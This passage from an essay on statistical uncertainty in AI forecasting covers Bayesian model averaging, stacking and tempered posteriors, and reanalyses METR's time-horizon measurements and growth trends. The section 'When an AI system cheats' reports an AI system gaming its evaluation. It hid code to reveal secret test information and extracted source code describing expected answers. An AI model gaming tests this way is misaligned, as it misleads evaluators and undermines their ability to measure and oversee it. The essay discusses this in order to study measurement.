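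They then derived how much the comparison of two linear regression models varies from sample to sample. Write B₁₂ for the Bayes factor, the ratio of the models' marginal likelihoods. If both models assume a noise variance of σ² and the real noise variance is σ*², then

Var(log B₁₂) = (σ*²/σ²) × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + ½(σ*²/σ²)² × ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two models' best approximations to the truth, and ‖H₁ − H₂‖² measures the flexibility they don't share. The weights are therefore least reliable when the best approximations differ greatly, when the models have much flexibility they don't share, and when both understate the noise.

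The first condition complicates Draper's advice to include models with substantially different predictions. The advice makes sense for choosing candidates, since near-duplicates add little, but Oelrich and colleagues show that a small set of widely separated models is likely to produce overconfident weights. David Spiegelhalter, discussing Draper's paper, suggested that a few distinct models are enough for small samples, while large samples need much finer gradations. The weights in the table above, computed from only ten realistic attacks, are some way from collapse. Collapse is a greater danger if a forecaster computes weights from thousands of benchmark runs.

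### Stacking

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call Bayesian model averaging "flawed" in the M-open setting and recommend stacking instead. Stacking doesn't ask which model is most probably true. It chooses the weights for which the combined forecast best predicts data that the models have not seen. With K models and n observations, the weights are the solution to

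maximise over w: Σᵢ log [ Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ], with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

The term p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) is the probability that model k gives to observation i after being fitted to all the other observations. Its logarithm serves as a score, which is higher when the model gave more probability to what happened. Yao and colleagues also allow other proper scoring rules, which are scores that forecasters maximise on average by reporting the probabilities they believe.

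In the example with models at 40% and 60%, stacking weights the models so that their combined forecast matches the observed success rate. After 400 trials, that forecast is typically within 2.5 points of the true rate of 50%, and more data brings it closer. But if the true rate were 70%, stacking would put all the weight on the 60% model, and the forecast would stay at 60%. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) describes a related limit: a weighted sum of forecasts can't reproduce the true distribution if outcomes arise in some other way, such as by adding two random quantities. Stacking also assumes that the held-out observations resemble the cases the forecaster wants to predict.

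### Enlarging the model

Another option is to build one larger model that contains the rivals as special cases. The halving and five-step forms both belong to the family

success rate = a × scoreᵇ

with a = ½ and b = 1 for halving, and a = 1 and b = 5 for five steps. The forecaster gives a and b priors and lets the data update them. Draper prefers such continuous families where they are available, although he notes that some alternatives, such as the oil scenarios, have no natural continuum between them. The results from Oelrich and colleagues support this preference. In a continuous family each model has close neighbours, so a small change in the data shifts the posterior a little instead of moving all the weight to a distant rival. Adding a discrepancy term enlarges a model in the same sense.

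The method assumes that some member of the family is close to the truth, and it needs data that can distinguish between the members. Ten attacks by one system with a score of 0.6 provide evidence only about the product a × 0.6ᵇ, so the forecaster needs results for systems with different scores to estimate a and b separately. At a score of 0.9, for example, the halving model predicts a success rate of 0.45 and the five-step model predicts 0.59.

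A forecaster who includes every possible model still has to make assumptions. Draper points out that for just ten yes-or-no outcomes, the set of all possible probability models has more than 1,000 dimensions. Ten observations can't identify a good model in a space that large, so some assumptions have to come from outside the data.

### Tempered and coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, keep the wrong model but reduce how much it learns from the data. Ordinary Bayesian updating conditions on the model having produced exactly the observed data. Their method conditions on the model having produced data with a similar distribution. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) writes the coarsened likelihood as

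L_ε(θ | x) = P_θ( d(P̂_Z, P̂_x) ≤ ε )

where P̂_x is the distribution of the observed data, P̂_Z is the distribution of a dataset of the same size drawn from the model, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the tolerance. If d estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence and ε has an exponential prior, the result is approximately a tempered posterior, in which the analyst raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1.

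A power of 0.1 makes 400 observations count as 40. In the 40%-and-60% example, either model then almost never gets more than 99% of the weight after 400 trials. If the power stays at 0.1, though, one model gets more than 99% in about a quarter of datasets by 10,000 trials, so the power has to fall as the data grow. In the earlier example of 400 observations with a bias of 0.2, the same power widens the 95% interval from ±0.10 to ±0.31, and the interval then contains the truth about 99% of the time instead of 2%. The interval is still centred on the wrong value, and with a bias of 0.5 it would almost always miss the truth.

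The method therefore assumes that the model is only slightly wrong and that the analyst can say roughly how wrong it is. In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) note that choosing the tolerance can take dozens of long simulation runs. They found coarsening robust in many of their experiments, but it has no formal guarantee of correctness and failed in some simple cases.

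### Shared assumptions

All of these methods start from models that somebody chose, which may share a mistake. The halving and five-step forms, for example, both leave out repeated attempts, and adding forms with other numbers of steps would not change that. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that favoured using ensembles of AI risk models, argues that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions give similar estimates. This is right to the extent that the models' errors are independent.

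Suppose each of k models has an error with variance 1, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The error of their average forecast then has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. With ten models and a correlation of 0.8, this variance is 0.82, only 18% lower than a single model's. The average forecast's error has a standard deviation of about 0.91, but the standard deviation among the models' forecasts is only about 0.45. A forecaster who estimated the error from the differences among the models would therefore understate it by about half.

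John Tukey, also responding to Draper, objected that the answer can depend on how many similar models the analyst includes. If one model gives a wide interval and three give narrow ones, equal weighting gives the wide one 25% of the weight. If 12 models give narrow intervals, its share falls to 8%. Tukey preferred to take the most conservative result among the models that are reasonable in light of the data. This avoids the counting problem, but the forecaster then always reports the widest of those intervals, even if its model is less plausible than the others.

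### Models that fit alike and extrapolate differently

Past data can correct for shared errors only if the data cover the conditions of interest. They did not in Draper's second example, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper fitted six models of how temperature affects erosion of the rubber O-rings that seal the joints. Five of them gave practically identical curves across the observed temperatures, but at 31°F their mean estimates of the probability of erosion ranged from 0.54 to 0.97.

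Averaging helped here by widening the 90% interval to 0.33–1, from 0.5–1 in an earlier analysis that used only one of the models, and about doubling the variance. But it did so only because there were few data. Michael Lavine pointed out in the discussion that if many more flights had taken place above 53°F, nearly all the weight would have gone to the curve that fit best in that range. The calculated uncertainty at 31°F would then have shrunk towards zero, even though no shuttle had flown in such cold. Stacking has the same weakness, because every held-out flight would also come from the warm range. The most useful information about 31°F came from engineering, since the properties of rubber gave good reason to expect more failures in the cold. Rival curves for AI progress present the same difficulty, because they can fit past results equally well and diverge later.

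### Why averaging works for the weather

Weather forecasting provides some of the best evidence for model averaging. *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) studied 48-hour temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in the first half of 2000. The forecasts came from five runs of one weather model with different starting conditions. If the five forecasts had represented the uncertainty correctly, the observed temperature would have fallen within their range about 67% of the time, but it did so only 29% of the time.

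Raftery and colleagues first corrected each forecast for its past bias. They then centred a normal distribution on each corrected forecast and took a weighted average of the five distributions. They estimated the weights and the distributions' common width from the previous 25 days of forecasts and outcomes, and updated them as new outcomes arrived. The resulting 90% intervals contained the observed temperature 90.0% of the time. This slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because they chose the 25-day window partly by comparing coverage on the same data. But their 67% intervals also had almost exactly the right coverage, and the average forecast had a typical error 7% lower than the best single run's.

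The intervals became reliable mainly because they became wider. The 67% interval was 5.3 degrees wide on average, compared with 2.5 degrees for the range of the five forecasts. The averaged intervals were narrower only than those based on the historical spread of temperatures, although Jackson and colleagues cite this study as showing that averaging gives sharper intervals than raw ensembles.

The extra width came from the within-forecast variance, which Raftery and colleagues estimated by comparing forecasts with outcomes. This estimate includes errors that all five runs share, whatever their cause. The comparison also showed which runs were redundant. One run had the third-smallest error of the five but received a weight of only 3% in one example, because it was so similar to two better runs that it added almost nothing.

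AI catastrophe provides no such stream of outcomes. Suppose one model gives an annual probability of catastrophe of 0.1%, another gives 1%, and both start with equal weight. Ten years without a catastrophe would move the weights only to about 52:48 in favour of the lower estimate, and a century would move them to about 71:29. The AI systems in use would have changed many times by then, so the early years would be weak evidence about the later ones. Smaller incidents, such as ordinary cyberattacks, happen often enough to test models of them, but using them to choose between models of catastrophe requires an extrapolation like the one from 53°F to 31°F.

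## Reanalysis of measured data: METR's time horizon

Researchers can check a model of AI capability against plentiful test results, some of them public, but they have no comparable stream of outcomes for a model of AI catastrophe. One such capability model produces the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation, publishes for leading AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works on them, which is usually much less time than people take.

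### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if there are no reliable times. Each AI system attempts every task about six to eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

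METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, and h and β are the two numbers METR estimates. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and about a tenth of h if β is 0.6.

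Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve predicts success on about 37% of tasks that take a person 30 hours, and the suite contains no longer tasks. METR therefore has few results from tasks that Opus 4.6 usually fails, and it needs such results to put an upper limit on the model's horizon.

METR calculates intervals with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times and publishes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. METR's January 2026 note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* says the limits have historically been about a factor of two either side of the estimate, and wider for recent systems. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval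 from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A developer of the method, who wrote the note, said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the logistic curve holding at task lengths where METR has no data. An interval meant to cover sampling noise can therefore also depend on the model form.

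### What METR's March 2026 note found

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR refitted the data in many ways to see how much the horizons depended on its choices. Much of the note is about Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The table sorts the main findings into noise, bias and model form.

| Source of error | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Kind | What would reduce it |
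|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Noise, for a fixed population of tasks | More tasks |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Model form | Longer tasks, and results from many systems |
| A mistaken penalty in the fit | Up to 20% lower once corrected | Bias | METR corrected it in March 2026 |
| Including public tasks | 40% lower without them for Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% either way | Noise, or bias if systems trained on them | More private tasks |
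| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | Noise that causes bias | More timed attempts by people |

### Which tasks are in the suite

METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Running the same tasks more often would do little to reduce it, because an AI system tends to pass or fail a given task consistently. GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, and failed every attempt at another third. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) reanalyzed METR's public data and found that 83% of sets of attempts were either all passes or all fails, while a logistic model with independent attempts predicts about 60%. Luettgau and colleagues saw the same pattern on the GAIA benchmark.

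A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon by several hours. About 15% of the suite is public, so developers could have trained on those tasks. Removing them lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%.

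If Opus 4.6 had trained on those tasks, the higher figure would be biased. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign that it had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the drop mostly reflects noise in a small sample, which seems the better explanation on this evidence.

The published intervals cover random variation in which tasks are drawn from a population like the suite's. METR says they already account for the task distribution, but resampling the same tasks can't show how the results would change with a different population. METR concedes in its January note that the population behind the suite is not very well defined. When it enlarged the suite that month, it said in its announcement (METR, 2026) that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which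 slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. Differences between kinds of work can be much larger. METR reports in the January note that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

### Which curve to fit

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If a system passes 90% of attempts at some easy tasks, a curve that predicts 99.9% there has an average log score of 0.692, almost the same as the 0.693 for a curve that predicts 50%. Reducing this penalty makes the whole curve shallower, which tends to lower the 80% horizon and, for a system near the edge of the suite, raise the 50% horizon.

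METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

The note then tries about ten alternatives. One gives all AI systems the same slope. Another caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, to allow for occasional lapses. Others use curves with heavier tails, minimise squared error instead of the log score, or fit a flexible curve with no fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates of the 50% horizon differ by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates of the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Estimates for other systems generally vary less.

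METR cross-validated the curves by leaving out each task family in turn, fitting the curves to the rest, and scoring their predictions for the missing family. The curve with one shared slope did best on both of METR's scores, but several others, including the original logistic, did about as well. With the shared slope, METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, compared with the published 12 hours. The cross-validation result is a reason to prefer the lower figure, but not a strong one, because most of the held-out tasks were much shorter than either horizon.

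Until March 2026, METR's code mistakenly included a regularisation term that penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the horizons of weak systems and raised those of strong ones. More attempts per task would not have corrected this bias, because the fit uses only each task's average success rate, not the number of attempts. Anyone who finds a programming mistake like this can remove the bias it causes, but which of the reasonable curves to use remains an open question.

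Horizon estimates at high reliability levels depend even more on the form of the curve. With only two parameters, the logistic can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon. METR's January note says a flexible monotone curve would be better in principle, but the suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. Estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. If 2% were broken, the estimated 99% horizon would be zero for every system.

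### Errors in the human times

The logistic model treats the length of each task as known, but METR reports considerable error in the lengths in its March note. About 80% of single timed completions lie within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of expert estimates lie within a factor of 4. METR models these errors as normal on a log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.78/√n for the average of n successful completions and 1.05 for an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have estimated lengths. According to METR's January note, most of the longer tasks have no timed completions, so the lengths are least certain for the tasks that matter most in measuring the strongest systems.

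Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem, because the noise is in the predictor, task length, and not in the outcome. This noise flattens the fitted curve instead of averaging out. Tasks recorded as two hours long include some that really take one hour and some that take four, so success appears to fall more gradually with length than it does. If most of the data come from tasks the system can do, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

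The longest recorded task lengths are also likely to be overestimates. As an invented example, suppose true lengths are centred on one hour, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale. A task that an expert estimates at 16 hours would then have a typical true length of about 6.4 hours. If the 16 hours came from four successful completions instead, the typical true length would be about 13.4 hours. Random errors in the inputs can therefore bias the horizon upwards, even if each expert is as likely to guess too high as too low.

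Some errors in the human times are systematic, so timing more people under the same rules would not remove them. METR leaves out failed attempts by people, which probably makes the recorded times too short, since someone giving up on a task after six hours suggests that it takes longer than that. Arithmetic means would make the average times about 25% longer than geometric means. On the other hand, the people METR hires know little about the project behind each task, and a professional who already knew it would usually be faster.

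### The SIMEX correction

METR can't remove the noise from its task lengths, but it can add more and see what happens. This is the idea behind SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). METR first estimated how noisy the lengths were, using tasks with several successful completions and tasks with both an estimate and timed completions. It then added further random errors with λ times the estimated variance, made 200 such datasets for each value of λ, and fitted the horizon for each. Finally, it fitted the trend

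horizon with added noise / original horizon = exp(bλ)

and extrapolated it back to λ = −1, where the added variance would cancel the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the original multiplied by exp(−b).

For the standard logistic curve, the SIMEX correction lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. This corresponds to a trend in which doubling the noise variance raises the horizon by about 56%, but the 95% range of individual results at double the variance ran from no change to a 150% increase. METR concludes that noise could account for 25% to 40% of the logistic estimate on average, and warns readers not to rely too much on the numbers. SIMEX assumes that METR knows the size and form of the noise, and that the trend seen when adding noise continues when removing it. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Opus 4.5.

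METR also tried a simpler check that doesn't extrapolate, capping recorded task lengths at eight hours. This lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so extreme overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths can't fully explain the long horizons.

The noise correction also changed how much the choice of curve mattered. The table covers the four curves for which METR could calculate a corrected 50% horizon. The uncorrected figures are calculated from METR's corrected horizons and percentage changes.

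| Curve | 50% horizon before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12 h | 7 h 38 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min |
| Logistic, one shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min |

The longest estimate was about 1.4 times the shortest before the correction and 1.15 times afterwards. The range seems to have narrowed because the correction raised the implied slope of the separate-slope curve for Opus 4.6 from about 0.6 to about 0.8, close to the shared slope. Noise in the task lengths therefore probably caused some of the apparent disagreement over model form. An analyst who treated noise and model form as independent sources of uncertainty would count part of the error twice.

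### How much the choice of curve matters

METR concludes that most reasonable changes to the analysis lower recent 50% horizons but keep them inside the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. A rough calculation supports this. On the logarithmic scale, an interval of 5 to 66 hours corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.66. A 1.5-fold range between curves can add a standard deviation of at most 0.20, so the choice of curve would account for at most about 9% of the combined variance. Extending the range down to 6 hours 49 minutes, the lowest noise-corrected figure for the full suite, raises that share to at most about 16%, compared with the 98% that model form accounted for in the invented hacking example.

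Adding tasks would therefore improve this measurement more than adding curves. But an estimate that stays inside a wide interval can still be biased. Most of the alternative estimates are below 12 hours, so the published figure is more likely to be too high than too low. With only private tasks and a correction for noise, the four curves give estimates from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, just above the lower limit of the interval.

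The calculation also leaves out uncertainty from assumptions that all the curves share. Each curve measures a task's difficulty by the time humans take to do it, which METR calls a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard the task is for an AI system. METR lists this proxy and task selection as the two biggest sources of uncertainty.

### A shared curve for difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship between human time and AI difficulty instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of time. They used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In the fuller of their two statistical models, the log-odds that system j passes task i are

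αⱼ − βθᵢ, with θᵢ = f(log₂ Tᵢ) + family effect + task effect

where αⱼ is the system's ability, θᵢ is the task's difficulty for AI systems, Tᵢ is its recorded human time, and f is a flexible curve that never falls. The family and task effects allow two tasks with the same human time to differ in difficulty. They resemble a discrepancy term, since they represent what human time fails to explain. The model also allows repeated attempts at a task to be correlated. The simpler model keeps the flexible curve but drops these additions.

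In METR's March tests, flexible curves fitted to one system at a time did not beat the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian avoided the shortage of data by making all 26 systems share one f. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They then compared their two new models with METR's shared-slope logistic on 12 measures, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two rules score overall predictions of success, and the other two score the horizons around the 50% and 80% levels. Both models had better average scores on all 12 measures. For most individual systems the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the systems. The 12 measures are also not independent tests, because they use the same data and overlap heavily.

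The estimated f is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI systems. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

The new horizon estimates differ most from METR's for six systems that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the two new models and the shared-slope logistic give nearly the same fitted success curves. So the choice of model form mattered more for the six weaker systems than for Opus 4.6, even though the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the six systems' horizons.

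METR's published horizons are still a good guide to relative ability. After rescaling, the fuller model's ability estimates αⱼ match the published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the fuller model's own horizons do. The straight-line assumption distorts the conversion of ability into minutes much more than it distorts the comparison of systems.

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR measured human times well and that its tasks represent real work. Their model treats the recorded times as exact, so its task effect combines timing errors with real differences in difficulty. Separating the two would require another layer in the model for the true task lengths, and METR mentions Bayesian modelling of that kind as future work in its March note.

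### When an AI system cheats

The largest disagreement between estimates comes from a scoring decision. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The system cheated more often than any other public system METR had tested with its standard agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the system's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, the system extracted source code that described the expected answer.

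| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas estimates from different curves for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of about 1.5. More runs could narrow the interval under each scoring rule but wouldn't show which rule to use, because each rule defines a different quantity. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the system completes tasks without cheating, which may understate what it could do if it had no way to cheat. Counting cheating as success measures how often it can satisfy the scoring program by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts treats the remaining ones as representative, and it left METR with no data for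 several informative long tasks.

The right definition depends on the forecast. The first rule is a reasonable choice for estimating how much honest software work a system can do. But the ability to find and exploit flaws in a test may be relevant to forecasting cyberattacks, and scoring every exploit as a failure discards evidence of that ability.

METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the instructions affect how often systems cheat, so it could learn more by changing them, repairing the exploitable environments and running the tasks again. This is the kind of uncertainty Young describes, which data from a different source can remove but more of the same data can't.

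METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. From the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, it concluded that the system's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. In Bayesian terms, it relied mainly on prior information because the new measurement was so ambiguous.

### Longer tasks

By early 2026 the suite was running out of hard enough tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent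 systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The updated suite also includes work that a program can't easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence about research that depends on judgement.

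Longer tasks should help fill in the missing upper end of the success curve, but they are expensive to time. According to Newsroom America, METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite. If most of these lengths are expert estimates with errors like those in the March note, the true length of a task recorded as 40 hours could easily be from 10 to 160 hours.

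## Extrapolating trends: curves that fit the past equally well

A time horizon describes an existing AI system. To forecast later systems, an analyst has to fit a curve to the horizons measured so far and extend it. An error in today's horizon usually just shifts the forecast up or down, but an error in the curve grows as the forecast extends further ahead.

### Two doubling times from one table

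In METR's January 2026 table, the 50% horizon doubled every 89 days among systems released since 2024, but every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Both figures predate METR's March 2026 correction, which probably changes them only a little. Even a 20% cut to the newest horizons would remove about a third of one doubling from the roughly eight since 2024, lengthening the doubling time from 89 days to about 93.

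Suppose today's horizon is estimated at 12 hours, but the true value could be half or double that, which is about the historical width of METR's error bars. If the horizon doubles every D days, the forecast for t days from now is 12 × 2^(t/D) hours.

| Days ahead | 89-day doubling | 196-day doubling | Ratio of the two | Share of variance from the choice of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 24 h | 16 h | 1.5 | 23% |
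| 183 | 50 h | 23 h | 2.2 | 55% |
| 365 | 206 h | 44 h | 4.7 | 83% |
| 730 | 3,500 h | 159 h | 22 | 95% |

The last column uses the law of total variance on a logarithmic scale, with equal weight on the two trends and the factor of two treated as a 95% interval. An error in the starting value multiplies every later value by the same amount, so it stays constant on this scale. The measurement range, from half to double, spans a factor of four, and the gap between the trends exceeds that after about 326 days. Measurement noise therefore contributes more uncertainty than the choice of trend to a three-month forecast, but less to a one-year forecast.

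The two forecasts reach METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement after 37 and 81 days, when they still differ by less than a factor of 1.5. Unless METR has longer tasks by then, its suite will stop giving reliable results before the forecasts differ enough for new measurements to show which trend is continuing.

Some errors in the horizons hardly affect the trend. METR notes that errors are correlated across AI systems, which makes comparisons between systems somewhat more precise than the individual horizons. For example, if every recorded task length were 30% too long, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would be the same. A June 2026 study of horizons without visible reasoning gave a doubling time of 373 days under one noise model and 368 under another, a difference that changes a one-year extrapolation by about 1%.

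The difference between 89 and 196 days has another cause, the assumed shape of the trend. An analyst who uses 196 days assumes that one exponential describes the whole period since 2019, while one who uses 89 days assumes that growth sped up around 2024 and will stay at the new rate. Kwa and colleagues raised a third possibility, that training systems to act as agents gave a one-time boost and growth will slow again. Measuring the old systems more precisely would not show which of these will happen.

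### Four curves through the same results

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong in early 2026, compares several growth curves within one Bayesian model. The model comes from item response theory, a method for scoring exams whose questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. Here the AI systems are the students and METR's tasks are the questions:

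log-odds that system i passes task j = aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

bⱼ = c + k log Tⱼ + uⱼ

θᵢ = f(release date of i) + vᵢ

The first line compares the system's ability θᵢ with the task's difficulty bⱼ, and aⱼ is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. In the second, difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time Tⱼ, and uⱼ lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In the third, ability follows a curve f over time, and vᵢ lets systems released on the same date differ in ability. METR first fits a horizon to each system, then fits a straight line through the log horizons. Fitting all three lines together instead carries the uncertainty in the horizons into the trend.

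Four shapes were tried for f. With a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially, because difficulty depends on the logarithm of human time. The quadratic and power-law curves gave faster-than-exponential growth, although the power law could have given slower growth instead. The fourth curve levels off at a maximum.

All four curves fit METR's data about equally well. Their leave-one-out predictive scores (ELPD-LOO, the kind of log score that stacking uses) differed by at most about six points. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and results, were all about 0.067. But their forecasts differed widely. The 95% interval for the date when the 50% horizon reaches 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight line and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic. With the saturating curve, the horizon almost never reached even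 one month.

The near-tie between the curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's structure makes a near-tie likely. Each system has its own term vᵢ, so the model can estimate a system's ability mostly from its results on other tasks, whichever growth curve is used. If the score is calculated by leaving out single results, as is usual, it mainly measures how well the model predicts known systems' results on known kinds of task. Holding out every result from the newest systems would test the curves more directly, though with only a few systems to compare.

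Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that he expected some of the curves to fit the earlier trend badly. The author then refitted them to all the systems. The curves' scores now differed by at most about three points, but the full series has a visible bend that no single smooth curve follows well. The author preferred to leave out the early systems, partly because of this bend. That choice is reasonable, but it assumes that the early systems are weak evidence about current growth.

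The priors also deserve more attention than they got. The author let AI coding assistants choose them, judged them reasonable and published the code. The data don't determine the forecast on their own, and the author stresses in the post that the prior matters a lot here.

### What "80% success" means

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI systems. In the reanalysis, one standard deviation of difficulty not explained by human time is equivalent to multiplying that time by about 4.7, and two standard deviations are equivalent to multiplying it by about 23. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard for an AI system as an average 47-minute task.

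Because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an 80% time horizon can mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. The two agree at 50% success, but at 80% the hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it, so the marginal horizon is shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the straight-line model gives a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR's published figure was about 15 minutes.

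The author argued that the marginal horizon is the useful one for predicting success on a random task, and at first described METR's figure as close to the typical horizon. METR staff replied that their method is closer to measuring the marginal horizon. They fit each curve to all tasks, including the unusually hard ones, so the variation in difficulty already flattens the curve. The author agreed that calling METR's figure typical was wrong, but doubted that it matched either definition.

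A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got marginal 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent systems. He thought the disagreement probably arose because the reanalysis includes tasks whose human times are only estimates, so it mixes timing errors with differences in difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian's model does. The author found this plausible and expected the gap between typical and marginal horizons to narrow in a model that separated timing errors from differences in difficulty.

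As a rough estimate from METR's March figures, timing error would account for about a fifth of the variance in unexplained difficulty if 29% of tasks had only an estimated length and the others had two timed completions each. Removing that error would lower the factor of 4.7 to about 3.9. METR thought that Bayesian models with separate task difficulties were fairly unlikely to move horizons outside its published intervals, though it had not explored them thoroughly.

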